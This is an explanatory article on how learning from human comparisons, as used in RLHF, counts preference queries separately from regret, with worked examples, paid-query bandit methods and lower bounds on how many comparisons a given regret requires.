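# Counting preference queries separately from regret in learning from human comparisons

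## Learning from comparisons: regret and the number of queries

Learning from human comparisons is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what people want by asking them to choose the better of two options, such as two search rankings, two summaries or two chatbot replies. The system collects many such answers and moves towards the options people favour. Comparisons suit tasks where people find it hard to score an option or produce the ideal answer themselves, but can easily pick the better of two. Developers of language models rely on them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people choose between candidate replies and the model learns to write replies like those they chose.

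A system that learns from comparisons makes poor choices while it is still learning, and the reward it loses through them is its *regret*, written R. It also takes up people's time, because somebody has to make each judgement. A *preference query* is a request to a person to say which of two options is better, and the *query complexity* of an algorithm, written Q, is the total number of preference queries it makes over its run. Some researchers combine the two into a single total by subtracting an amount for each query from the reward. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, instead treat regret and query complexity as separate measures.

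Human judgements are scarce compared with the text used to train language models. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, learned from only about 30,000 pieces of such feedback. The French government's public service for comparing chatbots, described in *compar:IA* (2026), had gathered 250,000 preference votes by 7 February 2026, a large collection for the field but tiny compared with a pre-training corpus.

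### What happens in a round

Theorists study the problem as a *contextual dueling bandit*. "Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, and a gambler facing several machines can only find out which one pays best by spending money on them. "Dueling" means that options are compared in pairs, and "contextual" means that the best option depends on the situation. The learner plays for T rounds, where T is called the *horizon*. In the version where the learner may choose not to ask for a preference, round t goes as follows.

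1. A situation x_t arrives, for example a user's prompt.
2. The learner picks two actions, a_t and b_t, for example two replies to the prompt.
3. The learner either asks a person which of the two is better or does not ask. The *query indicator* Z_t is 1 if it asks and 0 if it does not.
4. If the learner asked, it receives the answer. If it did not, it receives nothing, but its two actions count all the same.

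Query complexity is then the sum of the indicators:

Q = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_T

Step 4 separates this problem from the ordinary bandit, in which the gambler sees the payout from each machine played. Here the learner never sees a reward and learns about people's wishes only from the answers to its queries. Sekhari and colleagues let an adversary choose the situations, so their guarantees hold for any order of arrival, whereas Ji and colleagues draw the situations independently from a fixed distribution.

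### From reward to answer

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the theory treats each answer as a random draw. Suppose every action a has a true reward r(x, a) in situation x. A *link function* σ turns the difference in reward between two actions into the probability that the person prefers one of them:

Probability that the person prefers a to b = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

The usual choice is the logistic curve, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If the rewards are equal, the person picks each action with probability one half. A difference of 0.1 raises the better action's chance to only 52.5%, a difference of 1 to about 73%, and a difference of 5 to more than 99%. Theorists also use a straight line, σ(d) = (d + 1)/2, for rewards whose differences stay between −1 and 1. With this line, a difference of 0.1 gives 55%. Both functions satisfy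 σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, which means that swapping the two actions swaps the probabilities.

The shape of the logistic curve makes some queries far more useful than others. Near zero the curve is steep, with a slope of 0.25, so a small change in the reward difference noticeably changes how often people choose each action. At a difference of 5 the slope has fallen to about 0.007. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, explain that when the true and estimated rewards both put a far above b, they predict almost the same answer, even if the estimated difference is badly off in size. The person's reply can then do little to correct the estimate. For rewards between −5 and 5, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, put the worst-case value of one over the slope above 22,000,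 and many older regret bounds include that number as a factor. Query complexity counts every query as one, whether its answer settles a close question or confirms an obvious one, and however much regret it adds.

### Two definitions of regret

The best action in situation x_t is a*_t. The loss of an action a in round t, L_t(a), is the reward of a*_t minus the reward of a. Researchers disagree about which actions' losses to add up.

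Sekhari and colleagues, who propose an algorithm named AURORA, count the losses of both chosen actions:

R = Σ_t ( L_t(a_t) + L_t(b_t) )

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, do the same for tasks of many steps. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, runs two policies (rules for choosing actions) in each round. Its regret for the round is the sum of how far each policy's value falls below that of the best policy. Wu and Sun describe this measure as standard in dueling bandits. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, average the two shortfalls instead of adding them, which only halves the regret.

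Ji and colleagues, whose algorithm is APPO, count only the loss of the action in first place:

R = Σ_t L_t(a_t)

Their reason is that a language model shows a user several candidate replies and the user takes the best one, so only that reply should matter. The formula does not quite match this reason, since it always counts the first action's loss, even when the user prefers the other action. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define a quantity that fits the reason better, *weak regret*, which counts only the loss of the better of the two actions in each round.

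A result can be good when regret counts only the first action and bad when it sums over both. In every round, APPO draws its second action uniformly at random from all available actions. Its two-action regret would therefore grow in proportion to T however much the learner knew, because a random action has the same expected loss in every round. One-action regret excludes that loss. The bounds on APPO's and AURORA's regret thus limit different quantities, so comparing the formulas does not rank the two algorithms.

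Which definition is right depends on how the system uses the second action. If it carries out one of the pair at random, as the version of AURORA for many-step tasks does, its expected loss at that step is the average of the two losses, so the two-action count is appropriate. If the second action is used only for comparison, the one-action count is defensible, but a good second action still helps the system learn. Zhang and colleagues show that low two-action regret forces both actions close to the best in value and hence close to each other, where the logistic curve is steep and answers are informative. Low one-action regret doesn't ensure this, because an excellent first action can be paired with a very poor second one, which makes the answer easy to predict.

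The definitions so far assume that rewards exist, but Sekhari and colleagues assume slightly less. They use a preference function f(x, a, b) that is positive when a is the better action and negative when b is. They require that f(x, a, b) = −f(x, b, a) and that preferences are transitive, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. These conditions guarantee that some action loses to no other, and regret measures how far the chosen actions fall short of it. When f is the difference between two rewards, their regret becomes the two-action formula above.

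The difficulty of a problem also depends on the *gap*, written Δ, which is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other action, across all situations. A learner whose remaining uncertainty is smaller than Δ can identify the best action in every situation and no longer needs to ask. Definitions differ in how they handle ties. Sekhari and colleagues assume that every situation has a single best action, while Ji and colleagues take the smallest nonzero difference. A positive gap is a strong assumption when situations are as varied as the prompts people type, because some of them will come arbitrarily close to a tie. Sekhari and colleagues therefore also prove a version of their result that does not assume a positive gap and depends instead on the number of rounds with a near-tie.

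### Eight rounds by hand

A recipe website can show a short, medium or long version of each recipe to readers, who use either a phone or a desktop computer. The true rewards, invented for this example and hidden from the learner, are 0.9 (short), 0.6 (medium) and 0.2 (long) on a phone, and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 on a desktop. The best action is short on a phone, by a margin of 0.3 over the runner-up, and long on a desktop, by a margin of 0.1. The gap Δ is the smaller of these two margins, 0.1.

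| Round | Reader | First action | Second action | Z_t | Loss of first | Loss of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phone | medium | long | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | desktop | short | long | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | phone | short | medium | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | desktop | long | medium | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | phone | short | short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | desktop | medium | long | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 | phone | short | short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
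| 8 | desktop | medium | medium | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The learner asked in rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 of the eight, so Q = 5 whichever definition of regret is used. Two-action regret adds up the losses of both actions, which gives 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.1. One-action regret adds up only the losses of the first action, which gives 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9. Weak regret adds up the smaller loss in each round and comes to 0.4.

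The learner makes a mistake in round 8. In rounds 4 and 6 the person happened to prefer the medium version on a desktop, and the learner treated that as the true preference and stopped querying. With a difference of only 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse action a 47.5% chance of winning a single comparison and about a 23% chance of winning two in a row. If the learner never queries about desktops again, it will incur another 0.2 of two-action regret with every desktop reader, without making any more queries.

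Suppose another learner always picks the right version first and, like APPO, picks the second at random. Its one-action regret is zero. A random version loses an average of a third of a point on a phone and a sixth on a desktop. With equal numbers of phone and desktop readers, the learner's two-action regret therefore grows by 0.25 per round, or 250 over a thousand rounds.

### Rounds, queries and regret

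Three numbers describe such a run, and they are easily confused. The horizon T (here 8) counts the occasions on which the learner had to choose. Query complexity Q (here 5) counts the human judgements it used, so it is a whole number between 0 and T. Regret R (here 2.1, if both actions count) is an amount of reward. You can count T and Q exactly from a log of the run, but you can't calculate R from it, because R depends on true rewards that nobody observes. Theorists prove upper limits on R, and experimenters compute it in simulations where they set the rewards themselves.

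Heavy use does not imply a large number of judgements. The French service that collected 250,000 votes had received more than 600,000 prompts by the same date. A query also does not in itself add to regret, which depends on the actions the learner picked. In the example, the learner lost more in round 8, where it did not ask, than in round 4, where it did. Nor do more queries guarantee lower regret. A learner that compared the medium and long versions for a phone reader in every round would ask T times and lose a full point each time, while a learner that knew the best actions from the start could have Q = 0 and R = 0.

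In practice the totals are linked, because the learner's only source of knowledge is the answers, and if it asks too few questions it keeps making errors like the one in round 8. Most of the literature on dueling bandits cannot show this link. In the ordinary dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and receives an answer in every round, so Z_t is always 1 and Q = T for every algorithm. Saha and Gopalan work in this setting, as do Zhang and colleagues (2026) and Ben Yahmed and colleagues (2026). An algorithm in this setting may have learned all it needs in the first hundredth of its run and still take an answer in every remaining round. Its regret then levels off while its use of human labour keeps growing, and the regret bound does not measure that growth.

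In the recipe example, an ordinary dueling bandit that chose the same actions would have had the same regret of 2.1 but made 8 queries. The three extra queries, in rounds 5, 7 and 8, would have been wasted on asking a person to compare a recipe with itself. Ji and colleagues point out that their algorithm becomes an ordinary dueling bandit when its threshold for asking is zero, because it then asks a person about every pair and its number of queries grows in proportion to T.

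Leaving Q out does no harm when users make the comparisons anyway, as when they click on one of two results on a search engine or a shopping site. It matters when somebody has to stop and judge, such as an annotator reading two long replies to a technical question. For the dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently judged each pair of replies, so each comparison took three to five preference queries.

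### Reading the bounds

Results in this field usually give an upper limit on how fast a quantity grows, written in *Õ notation* (read "soft O"). Saying that regret is Õ(√T) means that, for large T, regret stays below some constant times √T times some power of the logarithm of T. The notation leaves out the constant and the logarithms because they matter less relative to √T as T grows. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of T is about 14. A factor of 14 still matters to anyone paying for labels, and the hidden constants can be larger, so an Õ bound shows how a quantity grows but isn't enough to set a budget. Authors also differ in what they hide. Sekhari and colleagues leave out logarithms of T, so a quantity may still grow slowly with T even if T doesn't appear in their bound. Ji and colleagues leave out every logarithm except those of T, so when T doesn't appear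 in their bound, they are claiming that the quantity stops growing.

Bounds also contain a term for how much there is to learn. For a learner that chooses among a general class of functions, that term is often the *eluder dimension*, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013. It measures how many times a learner that has fitted the past data can still be badly wrong about a new point. In Wu and Sun's definition, a new point is ε-dependent on earlier points if any two functions in the class that nearly agree on the earlier points (their squared differences there add up to at most ε²) also differ by at most ε at the new point. Otherwise the new point is ε-independent. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it, at some fixed tolerance no smaller than ε. A table of n unrelated numbers has eluder dimension n for small ε, because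 each entry gives no information about the others. Functions that are linear in d features have a dimension of about d, up to a logarithmic factor, however many actions there are, because what the learner finds out about one action also helps it predict the others. The dimension never falls as ε shrinks, since smaller differences between functions then count. It limits the number of queries as well as regret, because a learner that asks only when the functions it has not ruled out disagree by some minimum amount can do so only a limited number of times before its data rule out such disagreement.

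## Charging for each query inside the reward

Regret and query complexity have different units, so adding them requires a conversion rate. If each query counts as c units of lost reward, the learner can try to minimize the total R + cQ, called the *folded objective*, where R is regret and Q is the number of queries. In the recipe example, the learner had a regret of 2.1 and asked 5 times, so its total is 2.6 if c is 0.1 and 7.1 if c is 1. An ordinary dueling bandit with the same actions asks 8 times, for totals of 2.9 and 10.1.

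Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that dates from a 2016 workshop, study this objective for numerical rewards, not for comparisons. In each round their learner picks one of K actions, or "arms", and decides whether to pay c to see the reward. It earns the reward either way. A query in this line of work therefore buys a number for one action instead of a preference between two. The learner knows the horizon T in advance and tries to minimise

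E[ Σ_t ( μ* − r_t + c·Z_t ) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, r_t is the reward the learner earns in round t, and Z_t is the query indicator, which the paper writes as Q_t. Krueger and colleagues call the whole expression regret, although in the notation used so far it equals the expected value of R + cQ.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives a medical example. Two treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 per patient, and after 200 patients the average difference between the treatments is tiny. An ordinary bandit algorithm cannot determine whether the trial should continue, because the £5,000 is not part of its problem. Once someone has decided what £5,000 is worth in patients' health, that cost can be subtracted from the reward, and the trial should stop when the next evaluation is worth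 less than it costs. The combined objective also gives researchers a single number for ranking two algorithms when one earns more reward and the other makes fewer queries.

When queries are free, the problem is an ordinary bandit. When the price is very high, query charges outweigh other losses, so the learner should either buy a few queries and then commit to one arm, or buy none and rely on its initial beliefs. Krueger and colleagues are mainly interested in prices between these extremes. They assume that the answer arrives immediately and that the learner can ask only about the action it has just taken. A fixed price per query leaves out the cost of keeping a person on call when the learner asks nothing.

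### Why paying to look makes learning harder

*Partial monitoring* is the general theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback may not reveal how well the learner did. Krueger and colleagues fit their problem into it by splitting each arm into two actions, one with a look and one without, which makes 2K actions in all. The feedback is either a reward or a blank. Theorists have sorted problems of this kind into four classes, according to how fast the worst-case regret of the best possible algorithm grows:

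| Class | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 |
| Easy | T^(1/2) |
| Hard | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | T |

Charging a bandit learner for each observation moves the problem from the easy class, where regret grows as T^(1/2) over T rounds, to the hard class, where it grows as T^(2/3). At a million rounds, T^(2/3) is ten times as large as T^(1/2).

The difference comes from arms that are nearly equally good. Telling apart two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 observations, because the number needed grows as the inverse square of the gap. In an ordinary bandit, each of those observations loses at most 0.01 in reward, or 100 in total. If each observation also subtracts 1 from the reward, the learner loses at least 10,000. As the gap shrinks, choosing the wrong arm loses less reward, but each observation still subtracts 1. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing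 the total subtracted for observations against the reward lost by settling for the wrong arm.

Two years before the workshop paper, Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, had found the same rate in a different setting. An adversary sets the rewards, and in each round the learner may buy the reward of as many of the N arms as it likes, at c each, including arms it did not play. Their algorithm's regret is at most of order

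(c·N·ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T·ln N)

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithms. If c is zero the first term vanishes and the familiar √T remains, so the price alone is responsible for the slower rate. Being able to look at arms it hasn't played does not rescue the learner.

*A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) relates charging for queries to problems in which a learner must take bad actions at some minimum rate to get information. If each observation adds c to the loss, observing each of k arms with probability p adds about c·k·p per round. This added loss enters the analysis in the same way as the reward lost through forced exploration.

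Total regret, including the query charges, is larger when the situation varies from round to round. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) considers d unrelated situations that arrive equally often. Each is a separate bandit problem with paid observations that lasts about T/d rounds, so each contributes a term of order (cK)^(1/3)·(T/d)^(2/3), and the d terms add up to (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The total still grows as T^(2/3), and having eight times as many situations doubles it.

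### Asking first and then stopping

Krueger and colleagues argue that in a bandit without situations, the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good, rather than spread the queries out over the run. If the learner doesn't query in this round, it enters the next one with the same information and one round fewer in which to use it. A query is then worth no more than before, so if it wasn't worth c in the earlier round, it isn't now.

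Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *The Price of Knowledge*. Any algorithm that mixes rounds with and without queries can be rearranged to run all its querying rounds first, in their original order. Rounds without a query reveal nothing, so the answers follow the same distribution as before. For the remaining rounds, the new version picks at random one of the actions the original would have taken without a query and repeats it until the end. Its expected loss per round is the average over those actions, as in the original, and the total charge for queries is unchanged. Every algorithm therefore has a version that makes all its queries first, then commits to one action, and does at least as well in expectation.

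The argument assumes that the rounds are alike. On the recipe website, a learner might have settled the question for phones after a few readers but still be unsure about desktops. Choosing not to ask about a phone reader doesn't determine whether it should ask about the next desktop reader, so a good learner may stop and restart its queries many times when situations vary.

### Why the usual ways of exploring never pay

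Standard bandit algorithms cannot find the stopping point, and most would never query. Under *optimism*, a learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each uncertain action. Under *Thompson sampling*, it draws one possible set of rewards at random from its posterior distribution. Both methods then choose actions as if the resulting rewards were known to be true, which makes paying c to see a reward a pure loss. They work in ordinary bandits because every action reveals its reward for free. In a paid bandit they can still choose which arm to try, but a separate rule has to decide whether to pay to see its reward.

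Schulze and Evans point out that learning from experience also fails. A learner that keeps a running estimate of each action's value will find that "play arm A and look" is always worth c less than "play arm A", so it will learn to avoid looking.

A more promising idea is to estimate how much the next answer would improve the learner's choice and query only if the improvement is worth more than c. A learner that uses this one-step calculation usually stops querying too early. Suppose it has looked at arms A and B 19 times each, every reward is 0 or 1, and its estimates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. One more success would raise B's estimate to about 0.52, and one more failure would lower A's to about 0.57. The learner would choose A whatever the next answer was, so the calculation gives that answer a value of zero. Yet there is roughly a one-in-four chance that B is the better arm, and several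 more looks might well reveal it.

For rewards of 0 or 1, a computer can in principle find the best plan by considering every possible sequence of answers. But the number of states of knowledge it must consider grows as T^(2K), which is on the order of 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Krueger and colleagues also rule out scoring each arm separately and picking the highest, because the choice between two arms can depend on the value of a third. They therefore use an approximation.

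### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Their *mind-changing cost heuristic* compares the price of changing the learner's mind with the price of being wrong. The learner pays for a look only while

c · m̂ < α · (expected regret of committing now)

The quantity m̂ estimates how many consecutive looks it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best. The expected regret of committing now is the reward the learner would lose by playing its current favourite for all the remaining rounds, averaged over everything it still considers possible. The constant α controls how readily the learner takes another look. As soon as the inequality fails, the learner commits to its favourite and never looks again.

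The estimate is m̂ = 2·((N + 1)·D)², rounded up and never less than 1. N is the number of times the learner has looked at a rival arm, and D is how far that arm's estimate lies below the favourite's. With several rivals, the learner uses the smallest m̂. The formula squares (N + 1)·D because an arm that is d successes behind needs a lucky streak to catch up, and the number of tries after which such a streak becomes likely grows with d².

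In the example with arms A and B, N is 19 and D is 0.1, so m̂ = 2·(20·0.1)² = 8. With a horizon of 10,000, 9,962 rounds remain after the 38 looks. If the learner's uncertainty follows a bell curve, it expects to lose about 0.025 per round by committing to A, or about 250 in all. With α = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 25. At a price of 2, the left-hand side is 16, so the learner asks again. At a price of 50, it is 400, so the learner commits to A.

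If the learner keeps asking at a charge of 2 per query and its estimates are still 0.6 and 0.5 after 49 observations of each arm, m̂ has risen to 50 and the left-hand side to 100. The expected loss from committing has fallen to about 80, which α reduces to 8. The learner would have stopped before that point. More data make its choice of arm harder to change and less likely to need changing, so both sides of the inequality increasingly favour stopping.

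Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on simulated arms with rewards of 0 or 1, a horizon of 10,000 and prices of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules:

- a calculation that values several looks in a row, using bell curves as an approximation
- querying in round t with probability 1/t
- querying until the underlying bandit algorithm would select only one arm

The heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more evenly across the two query charges. The last two rules ignore the charge, which explains why they sometimes did badly.

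Krueger and colleagues also compared the heuristic with stopping queries at a preset round, using six arms with success rates from 0.4 to 0.7 and subtracting 2 from the reward for each query. The heuristic did slightly better on average and was far less sensitive to the choice of α than the alternative was to the choice of round. This matters in practice because the best stopping round depends on the gaps between the arms' success rates, which the learner is trying to estimate.

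### Stopping rules with guarantees

The mind-changing heuristic has no proof that its regret stays low. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms that do, and shows how the total of regret and query charges depends on the charge per query, c, and the horizon, T. It proves that every algorithm has a worst-case total of at least order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The proof uses a set of coins, one of them slightly biased, with a bias equal to the cube root of c/T. This bias is hard to handle because a larger one would take fewer observations to detect, and a smaller one would add less regret if ignored.

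The paper's simplest algorithm, Fixed-N, makes a query in each of the first n rounds and then stops. Here n is proportional to (T/c)^(2/3), where c is the amount deducted from the reward for each query. Fixed-N matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If c rises eightfold, it makes a quarter as many queries, and the upper bound on its total regret, including these deductions, doubles. Because n is set before any data is collected, Fixed-N makes just as many queries when one arm is obviously best as when two are close.

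Worth-it-Width, another of their algorithms, adapts to the answers. To separate two arms whose values differ by Δ, it needs at most 8L/Δ² queries, where L is a logarithm that depends on T, the number of arms and the chance of error the user allows. Those queries reduce the reward by up to 8cL/Δ², while committing to the wrong arm for the whole run reduces it by TΔ. The two amounts are equal when Δ is the cube root of 8cL/T. Below that width, risking the wrong arm loses less reward than querying until the arms are separated. The learner therefore stops querying once it has either separated the arms or shown that they differ by less than the width.

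With two arms, 10,000 rounds, a charge of 1 per query and the error setting from Tucker and colleagues' experiments, the width is about 0.21 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Proving a difference of that size could take about 2,100 queries. The rule is conservative because it has to hold for every possible pair of arms, and real runs often need fewer queries.

Tucker and colleagues also propose a rule for situations that vary. The learner keeps an upper bound on how much it might lose per round. It makes a query when the amount by which the answer would lower that bound, multiplied by the number of rounds left, is at least c. Because this amount depends on the current situation, the learner can stop querying and resume later. The rule is a heuristic that the proofs do not cover. On 1,000 rounds of news recommendations from Yahoo's front page, with c set to 0.01 and 0.1, it did as well as a regression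 model that had seen all the data and had no query penalty, while Fixed-N requested more answers than it needed.

The mind-changing heuristic performed reasonably well against these newer methods. In two-armed tests at a price of 1, it committed earlier than the Yahoo rule and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. The savings on queries outweighed the mistakes when the horizon was short or the difference between the arms was small, but not when the horizon was long or the difference was large. Tucker and colleagues add in their supplementary material that Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than the heuristic at prices up to 1, but worse at higher prices.

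Worst-case rates can make learning with charged queries look slower than it usually is. When the best arm leads by a fixed gap, Schur and colleagues prove that the total of regret and query charges need only grow with the logarithm of T. Each inferior arm contributes an amount proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is its distance from the best arm and c is the charge per query. Confirming the best arm adds a term proportional to c. For an arm that trails by 0.1, (Δ + c)/Δ² is 10 if queries are free and 110 if c is 1. No algorithm that handles all such problems can improve on this total by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

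For problems without a helpful gap, Schur and colleagues keep the T^(2/3) rate but reduce the dependence on the number of arms from K^(2/3) to K^(1/3). With 50 arms, that factor falls from about 13.6 to 3.7. Their method also allows a different charge for each arm.

### Tasks with many steps

When each action affects which choices come next, as in a game or a robot's route, some rewards are not worth knowing. Every game of chess passes through the opening position, so knowing the reward for that position cannot help a player choose a move. Krueger and colleagues call such states *unavoidable* and argue that the learner should never query their rewards.

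They tested this in three small environments, running each for 4,096 episodes with per-query penalties of 1 and 10. The first was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. The second, called the "long-Y", was a ten-step corridor that forks at the far end, and only its two final states are worth querying. The third was a four-by-four grid with rewards along its diagonal.

Some of their learners used a single number of queries for every action, chosen by simulating the remaining episodes. Others estimated separately how much each reward was worth knowing and set the number of queries to

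k · (episodes left) · (value of knowing the reward) / c

If k = 1, 4,000 episodes remain, and knowing a reward adds 0.01 per episode, then learning that reward justifies 40 queries at a penalty of 1 per query, or 4 queries at a penalty of 10.

The learners with separate estimates did better in the long-Y because they skipped the corridor. In the chain they earned more reward than the learners with a single number, but they asked so many more questions that their totals were worse. Results in the grid were similar. Learners that never asked did remarkably well in the chain when the charge per query was high, probably because the task was difficult and the learners started out with optimistic beliefs. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these results as a rigorous test. Their learners estimated performance from a single simulated environment at a time, and they estimated value as if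 a query revealed the exact average reward, when it reveals only one noisy sample.

Schulze and Evans plan queries by simulating many possible futures with and without each one. An existing search algorithm, BAMCP, failed because its simulated learner made poor use of the answers. Queries therefore looked worthless in the simulations, so the real learner rarely queried and had little to learn from. Their version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated learner learn as well. With two arms that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, a deduction of 0.5 per query and more than 15 rounds, it scored close to a player who makes three queries and then always picks the better arm. It needed 200,000 simulations to do so. Tucker and colleagues later found that the mind-changing heuristic, which takes much less computation, scored higher on the same problem because it also did well in shorter runs.

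The heuristic did worse when Schulze and Evans applied it to tasks with many steps. They had no good estimate of m̂ there, so they replaced it with a hand-tuned constant. Over 25 random tasks, the heuristic averaged 48.5, against 60.2 for BAMCP++ and 55.7 for a simple rule of querying each action the first few times it came up. In the largest task, the simple rule scored 42.9, the heuristic 39.3 and BAMCP++ 32.9. BAMCP++ did worst there because the same number of simulations had to cover a far larger set of futures.

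Charges can also apply to information other than rewards. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the learner sees every reward without charge but incurs a cost when it measures the state its action led to. If it doesn't measure, it relies on its own estimate of that state. Its *costed return* is the sum of its rewards minus its measurement costs. Each measurement cost 0.05 in a chain whose goal gave a reward of 1, and 0.01 in the other three environments. The learner measured less as its estimates improved, and it achieved a higher costed return than two standard algorithms while learning at a similar speed. Those algorithms had to measure and incur the cost at every step, so the comparison shows the benefit of being able to skip measurements but not how well the learner chose when to skip them.

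## How many comparisons a given regret requires

A penalty of c per query gives only the tradeoff between regret and queries that suits that value of c. Reporting the two totals separately requires knowing the least regret a learner can achieve in T rounds with at most Q queries, for every Q. Most of this follows from how many comparisons it takes to find the better of two options.

### Telling two options apart

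Suppose that people choose the better of two options with probability 1/2 + g, and that the learner knows the margin g but not which option is ahead. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, give a test for this case. It compares the same pair again and again and stops early if one option pulls clearly ahead. Otherwise it picks the option with more wins when it reaches a fixed limit. For a chance of error of at most δ, the limit is

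(1/(2g²)) · ln(4/δ)

comparisons, rounded up. With δ = 0.05, that comes to 220 comparisons if the better option wins 60% of the time (g = 0.1), 877 if it wins 55%, and 21,911 if it wins 51%.

As with nearly equal arms in a bandit, the number of comparisons needed grows as the inverse square of the difference, because after n comparisons the share of wins typically lies within about 1/(2√n) of the true rate. Greater certainty requires relatively few extra comparisons. At g = 0.1, cutting the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% raises the limit only from 220 to 415.

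On the recipe website, the long version beats the medium one for desktop readers by 0.1 in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a margin of 0.025, so the test might need about 3,500 comparisons, while the learner in the eight-round example made two.

A learner that does not know the margin needs more comparisons. For that case, Wang and Ding use a test that stops once the share of wins differs from one half by more than a certain radius. The radius shrinks slowly as answers accumulate, because the learner checks after every answer and each check is another chance of a mistake. With δ = 0.05, the radius takes about 860 comparisons to fall to 0.1.

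### From margins to regret

If the learner makes Q queries about the two options and then commits to one, it can reliably detect margins larger than about 1/√Q. Suppose the true margin is slightly smaller than that. The learner then has a substantial chance of committing to the wrong option and losing about 1/√Q in every remaining round. Over T rounds, its worst-case regret is about

R ≈ T/√Q

A much larger or much smaller margin would do less harm, because the learner would notice a larger one, and a smaller one would make the wrong option nearly as good. The formula leaves out constants. For instance, a win-rate margin of g corresponds to a reward difference of 2g under the linear link function and about 4g under the Bradley-Terry model when the options are close.

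The querying rounds also lose reward, but not enough to change the formula if the learner stops querying as soon as the answer is clear. With a margin of g, it makes about 1/g² queries and loses about g on each, for a total loss of about 1/g. When g is above 1/√Q, this total is less than √Q, which is never more than T/√Q. If the learner instead makes a preset number of queries regardless of the answers, and one option is far worse, it loses a large amount in each of its Q querying rounds, and its regret is closer to Q + T/√Q.

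For a million rounds, with every constant set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives these values:

| Queries (Q) | Smallest margin detected | Worst-case regret (R) | Regret saved by one more query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 3,160 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 500 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many queries. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces regret by about 68,000, while going from 100,000 to a million reduces it by about 2,200.

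### A limit for every algorithm

Sekhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the tradeoff described so far by more than a constant factor. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order T^(1−β) on every problem, then on some problem it makes at least order T^(2β) queries. With β = 1/2, an algorithm with regret of order √T must query in a constant fraction of all rounds. With β = 1/4, order √T queries may be enough, but regret can then reach order T^(3/4). If R is the regret and Q is the number of queries, the bound is Q ≥ (T/R)², whose boundary is the earlier curve R = T/√Q.

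The proof starts from a bandit problem like the one that Krueger and colleagues study, except that looking at a payout is optional and carries no penalty. There are A arms, each paying 0 or 1. Any comparison algorithm can also solve this problem. When it proposes a pair of actions, the learner pulls the two arms in consecutive rounds. If the algorithm makes a query, the learner looks at both payouts and reports the arm that paid more as the preferred one, tossing a coin if they paid the same. Suppose the arms pay out 60% and 50% of the time. The first arm then wins 55% of these simulated comparisons, as the linear link function requires for a difference of 0.1. The regret is the same in both problems, and each preference query uses two looks. So if a comparison algorithm needed too few queries, it would solve the bandit problem with too few looks.

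To rule out such a bandit algorithm, Sekhari and colleagues compare two problems that differ only in the average reward of one arm. That arm trails the best by Δ in the first problem, and its average reward is 2Δ higher in the second, so it leads by Δ. Playing it in more than half the rounds loses at least TΔ/2 in the first problem, and playing it in half the rounds or fewer loses at least that much in the second. To keep its regret low in both, the learner has to tell them apart, which it can do only by observing that arm's rewards. Each observation supplies information proportional to Δ², so the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations. They set Δ to a multiple of T^(−β) just large enough that an algorithm with regret of order T^(1−β) must tell the two problems apart, so the number of observations it needs grows as T^(2β).

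The learner needs separate comparisons for every inferior action, so the number of queries also depends on the number of actions, A. Solving the bound for a target regret R gives order A·(T/R)² queries, so ten times as many actions require ten times as many queries for the same regret.

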